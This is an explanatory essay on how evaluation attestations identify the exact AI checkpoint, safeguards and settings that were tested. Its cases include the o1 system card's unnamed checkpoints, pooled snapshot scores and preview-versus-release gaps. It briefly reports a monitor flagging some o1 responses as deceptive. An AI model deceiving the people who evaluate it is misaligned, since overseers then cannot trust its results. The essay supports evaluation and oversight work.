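# Identifying the exact AI model and configuration that an evaluation attestation covers

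## What an evaluation attestation is, and what "the model" can mean

AI developers and outside specialists test models before and after release. In a typical evaluation, researchers give an AI system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Some evaluations measure what the system can do, for instance in hacking or biology. Others look for bad behaviour or examine the developer's safety procedures. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and what protections to add.

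An evaluation attestation is a signed statement in which an evaluator declares that it ran a described test on an identified model and obtained a stated result. A digital signature shows who made the statement and lets a reader detect later tampering, but it does not show that the statement is true or complete. Much evaluation reporting is not signed at all. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of technical methods for governing AI systems in use, classes the reports that cloud evaluation services produce as merely descriptive, because outsiders have to trust the developer to report honestly and completely. None of the three cloud vendors in its comparison signs evaluation results cryptographically.

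The evaluators who might sign include private organizations and government bodies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR (a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models), SecureBio and Accenture. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute work with developers under voluntary agreements, two of which OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, sees outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and to add independence and expertise. The number of evaluators will probably grow. NPR reported that in September 2026 executives of six AI companies signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

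According to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), regulators, researchers and deployers (companies that build products on a model) treat published evaluations as evidence about how a system behaves.

### Why a secret test makes identification matter more

Evaluators often keep their tests private, mostly for good reasons, which are set out in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry, ISED. A test of weapons knowledge may contain detailed questions and answers about making weapons. A full write-up of successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety measures) would show attackers how to repeat them. Any published test can also end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have already seen the questions. Developers can also generate new training material from released questions, so ISED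 concludes that only withholding a large proportion of a test reduces this risk substantially. Evaluators still disagree about how large that proportion should be. The US standards agency NIST applies the same idea in a voluntary programme that benchmarks submitted models on blind test data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

A reader who doubts a score on a public benchmark can run the benchmark herself on whatever version of the model she can reach. If her result is far from the published one, she knows there is a problem with the scoring, the settings or the version. If the test is secret, she has no experiment that would reveal whether the evaluator tested a different version from the one she uses, so she has to rely on the wording of the statement. The evaluator could publish a commitment to the questions, which is a value that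 fixes them without revealing them and lets others check them later. This would stop anyone from swapping the questions afterwards, but it would give her no information about the model.

Keeping the test questions secret doesn't justify being vague about the model, because a version identifier doesn't reveal any of them. ISED's list of things to disclose includes the version and settings of the tested model. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) also ask for the exact version and the active safety measures, even though they let developers replace hazardous details with a third party's statement.

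*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a template that opens with "In our opinion, based on the information provided to us, we rate", followed by a placeholder for the AI system's name. The assurance team later affirms that it must be independent of the organisation responsible for the system, and lists the roles it interviewed and the documents it reviewed. The placeholder is the weak point, because a signatory could enter a product name, complete every other line carefully, and still leave the reader unsure what the team had examined.

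### Weights, checkpoints and what surrounds them

A language model consists of its weights, which are numbers set by training, and its architecture, which is the plan of calculations that uses them. During training the developer saves copies of the weights as they stand at particular moments, and each copy is called a checkpoint or snapshot. Post-training is the later part of training, in which the developer turns a system that predicts text into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Each round of post-training changes the weights, so a single project can produce many checkpoints, some of which behave quite differently from others. The released model is the checkpoint and configuration that the developer makes available to users at launch.

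Safeguards are measures that reduce harmful output. Some are in the weights, because the developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Others are separate from the model, such as a classifier that screens requests or answers and blocks some of them. In a test of dangerous capabilities, refusals can hide what the model can do. Developers therefore sometimes provide a helpful-only variant, which is trained to comply and doesn't get the usual refusal training, so its weights differ from those of the product. This variant doesn't always score higher. McCaslin and colleagues point to two chemical and biological tests on which OpenAI's o1 did better with its mitigations than without them.

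A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns, so that it can work through a long task instead of answering one question. Inference settings influence how the model generates its output. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, gives temperature (a control on randomness) and reasoning effort as examples in its guidance for third-party evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance advises evaluators to record the model version, provider, test code version and all relevant settings, because the logs may otherwise be impossible to interpret later. The configuration record lists everything other than the weights that the evaluator or developer set for a test: safeguards, system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model), scaffold,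 tools and inference settings.

Users request a model by name. Some names are fixed to one checkpoint, while others are aliases, which the provider may switch to a different checkpoint.

Engineers also use "attestation" to mean a hardware attestation, which is a statement that a processor signs about the code and data loaded on it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the procedure for a funding agency that uses AI to help assess applications. The processor computes a hash of the program, the weights, the prompt template and the security settings. This hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the input changes. The processor signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, and an outside verifier compares it with a public list of approved hashes. An evaluation attestation differs in that it covers a test and its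 outcome, and a person or organisation is responsible for it.

### Three layers of a deployed system

Abraham and Bucknall divide what users interact with into a model layer, a system layer and a surface layer. Behaviour can change at any of these layers while the public name stays the same.

The model layer is the weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered a model under the identifier deepseek-chat since May 2024, and over nineteen months the model behind that name changed across ten documented releases. A customer whose software called deepseek-chat throughout would have used a series of different models without editing anything. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory and computation, is a subtler change to this layer. The hosting company Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq, another host,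 does not disclose the precision at which it serves the same model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that such choices can degrade a model in ways that barely show up in overall scores.

The system layer around the weights consists of system prompts, classifiers, document retrieval, tool access, and the routing rules that decide which model handles a request. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own programming interface (API) does not have. A customer can therefore get different behaviour from the same GPT-5 model, with the same weights, depending on which company's service they use. An evaluator who measures refusals through one service cannot assume that the result holds for the other.

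The surface is the means by which a person reaches the system, such as a chatbot or an API. The chatbot and the API may differ in model version, system prompt or classifier settings without any public notice, and a provider may substitute one model for another mid-session. A regulator who tests the chatbot therefore cannot reliably infer how the API behaves for the companies that build on it. Abraham and Bucknall worked from public documentation and ordinary API access, and could not see internal prompts or routing. Their examples show that these parts differ, but not how much the answers change in each case.

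One product name can therefore cover many tested objects. Two checkpoints, each with its classifier on or off and with or without a scaffold, make eight configurations, even with the same host and inference settings. OpenAI says that CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user, and later attacked the released system to find its weaknesses. "CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent" could describe either piece of work. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while OpenAI's API offers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Abraham and Bucknall could not determine from the report which dated version had produced the results.

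Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from model to system to several interacting agents adds sources of variance to the final result. A test of the entire product may well be closer to what users experience, but its result depends on more components, so readers need the attestation to name all of them.

### Three questions, and an example

Someone who wants to rely on an evaluation attestation has three questions to ask:

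- Which object did the evaluator test?
- Did that object produce the results?
- Is it the object now in use?

A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. An evaluator may record an exact identifier and still have no proof that the weights behind it generated the answers. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), which proposes cryptographic proofs of private models' scores, similarly separates proving a score from checking which model is in use. A proof can establish that the developer has some set of weights that achieves the score. The customer also wants to know that the same model is answering her requests, so the proposal adds a check at the time of use of the weight hash, a fingerprint computed from the weight files.

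A chain of custody exists when all the links hold, from the published result to the tested model and on to the model being served, and outsiders can check them. Abraham and Bucknall found no complete chain at any of the nine developers they examined. They call a change a "silent update" if it materially affects how a deployed system behaves towards users and the provider does not publicly disclose it. Such a change can make an accurate attestation out of date without anyone outside the company noticing.

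A fictional case helps keep the questions apart. A developer is preparing a model that it will sell as K-1. On 2 March, an outside evaluator tests a checkpoint called K-rc2 ("rc" stands for "release candidate") on a secret test of 200 items. The danger threshold is 50%, or 100 correct answers. K-rc2 scores below the threshold, and the evaluator signs a certificate of that result. On 20 March, the developer releases K-1.

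The threshold is invented but realistic. In sample wording that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for their standard, a score under 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test counts as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill, whereas a higher score is only minor evidence of danger and calls for further testing. A low score therefore gives people false reassurance if it came from testing the wrong model or configuration.

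The developer may have renamed K-rc2 as K-1 and released it unchanged, or it may have used the eighteen days for more post-training that would have raised the score past 50%. The certificate would be the same in either case. Saying that K-1 is below the threshold is a carry-over claim, which is a claim that a result obtained on one checkpoint or configuration also holds for another. It may be true, but the certificate alone gives no evidence for it.

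The result for K-rc2 also has gaps. If the certificate doesn't describe the safeguards, a low score could mean that the model could not answer correctly or that it refused to answer. An evaluator who used the developer's API knows which model name it requested, but has to trust the developer about which weights produced the responses. Someone who opens K-1 in June may also get a checkpoint that did not exist in March, because "K-1" could be an alias that the developer has since redirected.

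## Naming the checkpoint that was tested

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 on 5 December 2024, together with a system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. For the next two weeks, readers of the card could not tell whether many of its results described the o1 they were using or an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI then added the names of the checkpoints. Both versions of the wording survive, so readers can compare them to see what was unclear without the names and how much adding them helped.

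### The o1 card of 5 December

In the first PDF, OpenAI (2024) said its evaluations pertained to "the full family of o1 models". It added that exact numbers for the production model might vary slightly because of system updates, final parameters, the system prompt and other factors. OpenAI had already used the same caveat in its *o1 system card* of September 2024, which covered the earlier o1-preview and o1-mini.

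The rest of the document contained more specific descriptions. For dangerous-capability tests under its Preparedness Framework policy, OpenAI used "a near-final, post-mitigation model", meaning one that had gone through safety training. METR tested "an earlier checkpoint", and the US and UK government institutes tested "a version of the o1 model". Outside red teamers, who try to provoke harmful behaviour, worked with various snapshots between October and early December. None of these descriptions included an identifier, so nobody could tell from them whether METR and the institutes tested the same checkpoint. For the refusal tests, OpenAI wrote only "o1" or "the current version of o1".

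Readers noticed a problem because the new model scored below the old one on several of OpenAI's own tests.

| Test in OpenAI's card | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges, high-school level | 50% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges, collegiate level | 25% | 13% |
| Hacking challenges, professional level | 16% | 13% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 41.3% | 40.9% |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), at least a bronze medal in ten attempts | 37% | about 24% |

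The industry analyst Dylan Patel posted that o1 was worse than its preview in many ways. He guessed that OpenAI had quantized the model too heavily or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee posting as Roon replied that OpenAI had not run some of these benchmarks on the release version. Roon wrote that the released o1 should be better than the checkpoint behind the MLE-bench scores, because the earlier one was worse at following instructions.

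This explanation is plausible. In the card, OpenAI attributed the gap on the hacking challenges largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. But the explanation appeared on social media, and the card had no hacking score for the released model to confirm it.

The comparison had another flaw. The December card's o1-preview scores came from the final, deployed checkpoint, whereas the September card had used a near-final one, so the December tables compared a finished o1-preview with an unfinished o1. OpenAI disclosed this in a note under its overview of the persuasion tests, where a reader puzzled by the hacking scores would have had no reason to look.

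Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the exchange with Roon in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (December 2024). He had already drafted a review of the card, and blamed its odd scores on bad methodology, before he realised that much of it described a different checkpoint. He mainly objected that the card, which is meant to establish whether o1 is dangerous before release, used the name "o1" for results from a model that an employee called weaker, without a clear warning. He also complained that he could find no tests of o1 pro, a more powerful version that OpenAI offered alongside o1. He sent OpenAI a draft on 11 December and had received no substantive reply by the afternoon of 13 December.

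Roon's defence was that these tests are meant to certify that a model is not dangerous, not to show off its abilities. This seems to make the problem worse, because an understated score on a danger test gives the public false reassurance, while a company that understates its model in a marketing table harms mostly itself.

### The names OpenAI added

In the later web version of the card, OpenAI (2024) names two checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release. It says it ran its safety evaluations (such as refusals and jailbreaks), chain-of-thought safety tests and multilingual tests on o1-dec5-release. The external red teaming and the Preparedness tests used o1-near-final-checkpoint. Further post-training on the same base model between the two checkpoints improved how well o1 followed formats and instructions. OpenAI judged that its earlier results still applied after this training,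 which is a carry-over claim.

The top of the web page still gives 5 December as the date of the last update. OpenAI discloses only in a footnote that it added the section on 19 December, six days after Mowshowitz had given up waiting for an answer. The timing suggests a response to the criticism, although OpenAI gives no reason. According to another footnote, the card does not cover an improved o1 that OpenAI launched on 17 December, two days before it named the release it had tested.

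Mowshowitz had concluded that the refusal tests were not run on the released model, and he had assumed from METR's strong results that METR had the final model. According to OpenAI's new text, he was wrong about both. He had spent hours reading the card closely, so ordinary readers who inferred versions from scores are unlikely to have done better.

Several results in the corrected card remain hard to place:

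- OpenAI assigns all the external red teaming to o1-near-final-checkpoint, but the red-teaming section still describes various snapshots from over two months. Transcripts from Apollo Research, one of the outside testers, call the model "o1-redteam", which is not on the list.
- The Preparedness tests include scores for a "pre-mitigation" o1, which had different post-training and therefore different weights. This model either shares the name o1-near-final-checkpoint with another set of weights or has no name.
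- OpenAI reports that a monitor flagged 0.17% of "o1's responses" as deceptive. According to its description of the test, the responses came from o1-preview. The added section assigns chain-of-thought safety tests to o1-dec5-release.

OpenAI did better with the next model in the series, o3-mini. The *o3 mini system card* says that OpenAI used a near-final checkpoint only for red teaming and two persuasion tests with human raters, and that "o3-mini" means the launched checkpoint unless otherwise noted. A reader can therefore work out which checkpoint produced each score in the card.

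### A standard for naming versions

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, lets reviewers score version naming. The team revised its drafts after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, and a reviewer gives each criterion no point, half a point or a full point. The scores cover only reporting, so a clear report of a badly designed test can score well, and a high score doesn't mean that the model is safe. The information must also be in the document under review, so Roon's posts would not have counted toward OpenAI's score.

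To meet the minimum for criterion 3(i), which covers the tested version, a developer must state which instances of the model it used in the evaluations. It must specify whether any of them was identical to the version it later deployed and, if so, label that one. It must also state whether each instance had full, reduced or minimal deployment safeguards. The developer may describe the versions once for the whole report, but it must label every evaluation with the version used.

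A developer that tested the deployed model earns full credit by meeting the minimum. A developer that tested only earlier or alternative versions must also estimate how far their capabilities differ from the deployed model's. McCaslin and colleagues accept a brief qualitative description, because no established method exists for measuring the difference. OpenAI's added sentence about incremental improvements might therefore have been enough for full credit on this point.

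The standard gives example wording for an imaginary model, Apex 2.7. The developer tested a near-final version without mitigations, "Apex 2.7-pre", and a final version with them, "Apex 2.7-post", which it describes as identical to the public release. Each has a timestamp to the second. This is far better than "a version of Apex", but the timestamps would be ambiguous in a real document. The final version's date, 15/12/2024, puts the day first, while the release date, 1/20/2025, puts the month first, so the near-final version's date, 1/11/2024, could be 1 November or 11 January. November is more likely for a near-final checkpoint, but the reader has to infer it. The example also omits the time zone and whether the timestamp records when the developer saved the weights or ran the test.

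### What to record

The o1 case and the STREAM criterion together suggest a short record for each checkpoint, which the evaluator can fill in with the developer's help. For K-rc2, the fictional release candidate that an evaluator tested on 2 March, it would have these entries:

- A unique identifier. The developer assigns it to one set of saved weights and never uses it again. "K-rc2" is good enough if the developer never overwrites K-rc2 with a corrected version under the same name.
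- A timestamp for the moment when the developer saved the weights, with the year first and a time zone. The test dates go on a separate line, because an evaluator may test an old checkpoint.
- The training stage. This means the steps that the model had completed, including any safety training, and whether it is a helpful-only variant. "Near-final" is not enough, because it does not tell the reader what the developer did afterwards.
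- The relation to the release: identical, different or not yet known. On 2 March the evaluator could honestly write only "not yet known", since K-1 came out on 20 March. The developer can add a dated and signed statement later.
- A label on every result, next to the number.

Authors are more likely to skip the label than any other entry, because a general statement at the front seems to make it unnecessary. But people copy single numbers into slides, news stories and other companies' comparison tables without the general statement. General statements can also be inaccurate when a document has many contributors, as the deception result in the o1 card suggests. If OpenAI had printed the checkpoint's name in each column heading, readers would not have needed Roon to explain the MLE-bench scores.

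If an evaluator works through the developer's API, the identifier records only which checkpoint the developer claimed to provide. This is still useful, because a specific claim can later turn out to be false, whereas "a version of K" would be true of almost anything the developer might have provided.

### Names that do not identify a checkpoint

A family name covers several models, so a result from one can be mistaken for a result from another. OpenAI's "full family of o1 models" included o1-preview, o1-mini and o1, each with its own checkpoints. The 0.17% deception figure came from o1-preview's responses. Attributing it to "o1" is not plainly false if "o1" means the family, but a reader who takes "o1" to mean the new product will wrongly think the figure describes that product.

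The phrase "a version of" indicates that the model has several versions but doesn't identify which one was tested. It may be accurate, and an author may choose it out of caution when the developer hasn't supplied a name. In that case, the author should write that the developer did not supply one, so the reader knows that the information is missing and who could provide it.

Aliases are more misleading because they look like exact identifiers. "GPT-4o" is the comparison model in both the September and the December cards, but in the December card OpenAI warns that the persuasion results may differ slightly from the earlier ones, partly because it used the latest GPT-4o in production, which took more user preference data into account. A reader who compares the two GPT-4o scores is therefore comparing two different models. The o3-mini card also takes its comparison values for "live models" such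 as GPT-4o from their latest versions. A baseline needs an identifier and a date as much as the main model does, because a claim such as "no more capable than GPT-4o" depends on which version of each model was tested. An alias can also come to refer to a different model after the evaluator has signed, so it is a poor choice for an attestation even if everyone knows what it refers to on the day of signing.

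### Scores pooled over several checkpoints

Some sets of published results don't describe any single checkpoint, because the developer tested several and reported the highest scores. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes this practice. Anthropic tested multiple snapshots with safety training, multiple helpful-only snapshots and the final release candidate. Some did better on tests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and others on tests of hacking or autonomy. Anthropic included the scores of all the snapshots in its final assessment, which it calls a conservative approach. Many of its dangerous-capability results come from "whichever snapshot scored highest".

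This is a sensible way to decide whether to release a model. If the worst that any snapshot can do is acceptable, the developer does not have to worry about which one it tested. The practice also covers cases where a helpful-only variant scores below a safety-trained one.

The only firm conclusion from a maximum is that no tested snapshot scored higher on this test under these conditions. If the best snapshot of K had answered 90 of the 200 questions correctly, every tested snapshot would have been below the danger threshold of 100. That result would also cover the release if it was among the tested snapshots, but not a checkpoint the developer trained afterwards.

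The maximum does not give the released model's score. It also tends to overstate the snapshots' ability, because the highest of several noisy results is partly luck. Suppose that K had five snapshots, each with a true success rate of 46%, and that all answers were independent. A single snapshot would reach 100 correct answers about 14% of the time, while the best of the five would reach it about 54% of the time, even though none has a true rate above the threshold. Real snapshots from one training run tend to fail on the same questions, so the effect would probably be smaller. Overstating ability is the safer error in a danger test, but it is misleading when someone uses the maximum to measure progress. A developer that tests three snapshots one year and eight the next can expect a somewhat higher maximum even if its models have not improved.

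Reporting the highest score on each test can also combine results that no single model achieved. If one snapshot of Opus 4.6 had the best biology score and another had the best hacking score, Anthropic may never have had one set of weights with both scores. Reporting the highest score is cautious only when higher scores indicate more risk. On a refusal test, the cautious figure is the lowest refusal rate of any snapshot, and reporting the highest would make the developer look better.

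Pooled figures can be hard to spot in charts. In one chart of agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, OpenAI plotted the higher of o1's pre-mitigation and post-mitigation pass rates "for ease of visualization". The explanation is in a footnote, so someone who reads only the chart will take the bar to be one model's result.

Pooling also complicates the default labels that developers now use. Near the start of the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic states that every evaluation refers to the final, publicly available snapshot unless otherwise specified. Two pages later, it makes an exception for many dangerous-capability tests. The two statements are consistent only if Anthropic marks every result the exception covers, and a reader who finds an unmarked biology score has to decide which statement to trust.

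In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 used a similar default, under which results come from the final snapshot, with safeguards, unless Anthropic specifies otherwise. Its summary gives a good example of a marked exception by naming the version behind each finding in a test of whether the model could run an influence campaign by itself. Anthropic reports that the helpful-only version fell well short of the necessary capability, while the fully trained model refused the tasks. Anthropic still tests several snapshots during training and bases its final risk decision on the release candidate together with the trend leading up to it.

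An attestation of a pooled result should list the snapshots, name the one that scored highest, and give the release candidate's own score beside that maximum. The evaluator can add these details without losing the benefits of pooling. If there are three snapshots and the attestation gives all three scores, readers can check the maximum themselves.

### Two checkpoints called Claude Mythos Preview

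Even a careful outside evaluator can end up with two results under one model name. The UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. In April 2026 the model succeeded in 3 of 10 runs. In May the institute reported that a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 runs on the same range. Readers can tell that the two figures describe different checkpoints because the institute said so. Otherwise, they might mistake the May result for a correction of the April one, or for a lucky second attempt by the same model. They might also combine the two and report 9 successes in 20 runs, a 45% rate that describes neither checkpoint.

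Ten runs per checkpoint are too few to conclude that the newer one is twice as good at attacking networks. If the runs are independent, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. These ranges overlap over most of their length.

If an evaluator randomly splits the 20 runs, 9 of which succeeded, into two groups of ten, the groups will differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time. A gap of this size would therefore be unsurprising even if the two checkpoints were equally capable. But the results also fit a large improvement, so they don't show that the checkpoints are equally capable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need roughly 42 runs of each checkpoint. Even then, a clear difference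 could be attributed to the weights only if the scaffold, the tools and the limits on each run had stayed the same.

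## When the tested checkpoint is not the one released

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time, from months to days according to Chivers (2025) in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*. In the Financial Times article, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, a former technical employee also called it bad practice to test intermediate versions of a model still in development. OpenAI answered that those checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

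These two positions conflict less than they seem to. The employee was stating a rule, that a company should evaluate what it releases, while OpenAI was making a factual claim about particular pairs of checkpoints. That claim may well have been true, but only OpenAI could check it. "Nearly identical" is also vague, since two checkpoints can share a base model and almost all of their training and still differ on the one test that matters. Neither The Decoder nor City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports any scores that OpenAI offered in support. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI 13 Altman at TED and OpenAI cutting corners on safety*, thought that nobody could test a model properly in a few days, and that testing a version different from the release was even more hopeless.

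In questionnaire answers that appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI later said that outside assessors had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of o3, the model at the centre of the story. If so, the complaint has less force for o3 than the news coverage suggested. But in the quoted answer, OpenAI does not say which assessors received which checkpoints, and a launch candidate is the released model only if the developer launches it unchanged.

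### Why outside testing starts before training ends

Some dangerous abilities take a long time to find. GPT-4's testers had up to six months, and Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* relays that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If an evaluator waits for the final weights and then needs two months to test them, the developer has to delay the release of a finished product by two months, which few developers will agree to do.

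Early access also gives the developer time to act on what testers find. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it gave outside teams early checkpoints and versions with fewer mitigations, and some teams could read the model's reasoning. If a team finds a serious problem and the developer trains it away, the release will differ from the tested checkpoint because the testing worked. A strict rule that only the release may be tested would prevent this kind of work.

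It is better to do the slow, exploratory work on an early checkpoint and then repeat whatever can be repeated, most obviously the automated tests, on the final one. In September 2026, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Fortune that re-running benchmarks under different conditions to get the best score "can be done in a very tight timeframe" (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay*, 2026). They were talking about marketing, but a company that can rerun a benchmark at short notice to improve its launch announcement can presumably rerun an automated danger test too. Tests that need dozens of human experts are harder to repeat quickly.

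Contracts are another reason to rerun tests on the released model. In the excerpts OpenAI published from its agreements, confidential information includes the outputs of any snapshot not released to the public. The confidentiality clause makes an exception for noncommercial research results from the generally available version, though a separate clause still requires OpenAI's approval before assessors publish work they did for it. Even so, an evaluator whose only results come from an unreleased checkpoint has less freedom to describe them, even after the product comes out, because that checkpoint is still unreleased.

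### Cases where the two versions differed

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Its announcement cited a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. That rating was enough for second place, but it belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and that users could not download. When LMArena added the released version, it ranked 32nd. Meta had disclosed the difference in the announcement's wording and in a note to a chart, but LMArena said afterwards that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model.

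The gap was longer for o3. On 20 December 2024 ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, published results for a preview of the model. The preview solved 75.7% of the puzzles in ARC Prize's semi-private set within the benchmark's cost limit, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. Quartz reported that OpenAI planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January and the full o3 shortly afterwards, but o3 came out on 16 April 2025. ARC Prize tested the released model and measured 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one.

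OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the December preview, that it had tuned the release for chat and product use, and that every compute tier on offer was smaller than the one ARC Prize had tested. Unlike the release, the preview had also trained on part of the benchmark's public training set. The fall from 75.7% to 53% therefore reflects changes in both the weights and the computation spent on each puzzle, and the two effects can't be separated using the published scores. ARC Prize sensibly labelled the December scores "preview" to distinguish the two models.

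In both cases, the tested version did better than the released one. That is bad for a customer who chooses a model by its ranking. For a test of dangerous capabilities, it is the safer error, because the public gets a weaker model than the one the evaluator tested.

The opposite error occurred with GPT-4. Before its release in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself without human help, and found early versions ineffective at this. OpenAI's system card said that the testers did not have the final version, which had improvements relevant to some of the factors that had limited the earlier ones, such as a longer context and better problem-solving. In December 2024, the o1 system card raised the same concern about that model's hacking and machine-learning scores.

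There is reason to expect that the release will more often be more capable than the tested checkpoint, which is the dangerous case for capability tests. McCaslin and colleagues note that earlier snapshots may have substantially different, and often lesser, capabilities. Developers use further training to improve their models. For tests of good behaviour, the dangerous case is a release that does worse than the tested checkpoint, for example by refusing fewer harmful requests. An attestation that relies on carry-over should therefore state which direction of change would make its conclusion false.

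### What can support a carry-over claim

The support that takes the least work is an account of the training between the tested and released checkpoints. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer could describe the important differences, such as the length of training, and propose their likely effect on performance. This account is useful only if it is specific. An evaluator who tested for biological knowledge wants to know whether the later training included biology material, how much training there was, and what the developer was trying to improve. A phrase like "small incremental improvements" gives none of these details. A general aim such as better instruction-following is not enough either, because a model that follows instructions better can score higher on a hacking test without having learned anything about hacking. Because the developer has an interest in the answer, the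 evaluator should attribute the account to the developer in the attestation.

The o3-mini card shows how to limit such claims. OpenAI (2025) ran a final sweep of its dangerous-capability tests before releasing the model on 31 January 2025. Only the red teaming and the two persuasion tests, which needed human participants, were left on the near-final checkpoint. In one red-teaming exercise, participants questioned three anonymous models side by side and rated how safe the answers were. In another, which began on 4 January, the company Gray Swan invited members of the public to try to jailbreak the near-final checkpoint. Their average success rate was 3.6%, compared with 3.7% for o1-mini and 1.9% for o1. Repeating either exercise on the launch version would have required bringing the participants back.

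OpenAI's claim that these results carry over to the release is also limited to its conclusions. It "determined that risk recommendations" based on the near-final results remained valid, which leaves open whether the scores would be the same. If 5% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the launched o3-mini instead of 3.6%, the recommendation might well still hold. Limiting the claim this way is reasonable, since a broad category can tolerate small changes that a precise score can't. But OpenAI gives no comparison of the two checkpoints to support it, and cites only their shared base model and the small amount of later training.

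An evaluator can also measure the difference between the two checkpoints with a partial rerun. McCaslin and colleagues suggest testing both versions on a benchmark that is still hard enough to tell them apart. Unless that benchmark is the secret test itself, the evaluator must infer the secret test score from the benchmark score, and the error can be large. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) measured how well a few known scores predict the rest of a new model's results, using older models as a guide. For eight models from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-4.1, the median error ranged from 6.0 to 12.4 percentage points with one known score, 3.3 to 7.5 with five, and 0.5 to 3.7 with ten. These figures probably overstate the problem, because two checkpoints from the same training run should be easier to relate to each other than two unrelated models are. Even a smaller error could matter, though, if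 a result lies within a few points of a threshold.

Rerunning a sample of the secret test avoids that inference. The evaluator should draw the items at random after the developer has fixed the release weights, and should not tell the developer which items were chosen. The sample should include items that the first checkpoint passed as well as items it failed. Repeating only the failures would save money and could reveal new abilities, but it could not detect losses. It could also show gains where the model has not improved, because answers vary from run to run and even the original checkpoint would get some of its earlier failures right on a second attempt.

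A developer that fully reruns a test on the released model doesn't need to claim that an earlier checkpoint's result carries over. In a late 2025 comparison of eight developers, the Future of Life Institute recorded, in its row on biological and chemical risk, that the final rounds of safety evaluations used the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and GLM-4.6. The row has no such entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Qwen3-Max, but the missing entries don't prove that their developers tested something else. Anthropic also uses the final snapshot by default in its 2026 cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5, except for pooled scores. Large developers can therefore rerun at least their automated tests on the final model.

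An evaluator who can't count on rerunning the tests can leave a margin from the start. If the danger threshold is 50% and later training might plausibly add 5 points, the tested checkpoint should score clearly below 45%. Choosing the 5-point figure is still difficult, but it forces someone to write down how much the model can change before the conclusion no longer holds.

### Working through K-rc2 and K-1

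Suppose that K-rc2, the fictional release candidate, got 84 of the 200 secret items right in March. That is 42%, below the danger threshold of 50%. After K-1 is released, the evaluator runs the same items on it under the same conditions, and K-1 gets 96 right, or 48%.

Both scores are under 100 correct answers. But the 200 items are a sample of the questions that the evaluator might have asked, so each score is only an estimate of the model's success rate on questions of this kind. With p for the observed proportion and n for the number of items, the usual approximate 95% interval is:

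p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For K-rc2 this gives 42% ± 6.8 points, or 35.2% to 48.8%. For K-1 it gives 48% ± 6.9 points, or 41.1% to 54.9%. The evaluator can say with 95% confidence that K-rc2's rate is below 50%, but can't say the same of K-1. Applying K-rc2's certificate to K-1 would have meant making a claim that the test of K-1 does not support.

The top of K-rc2's interval was 48.8%, so a rise of more than 1.2 points would have put it above the 50% threshold. To allow for a 5-point rise, an evaluator would have needed K-rc2 to get no more than 76 items right, the highest score whose interval ends below 45%.

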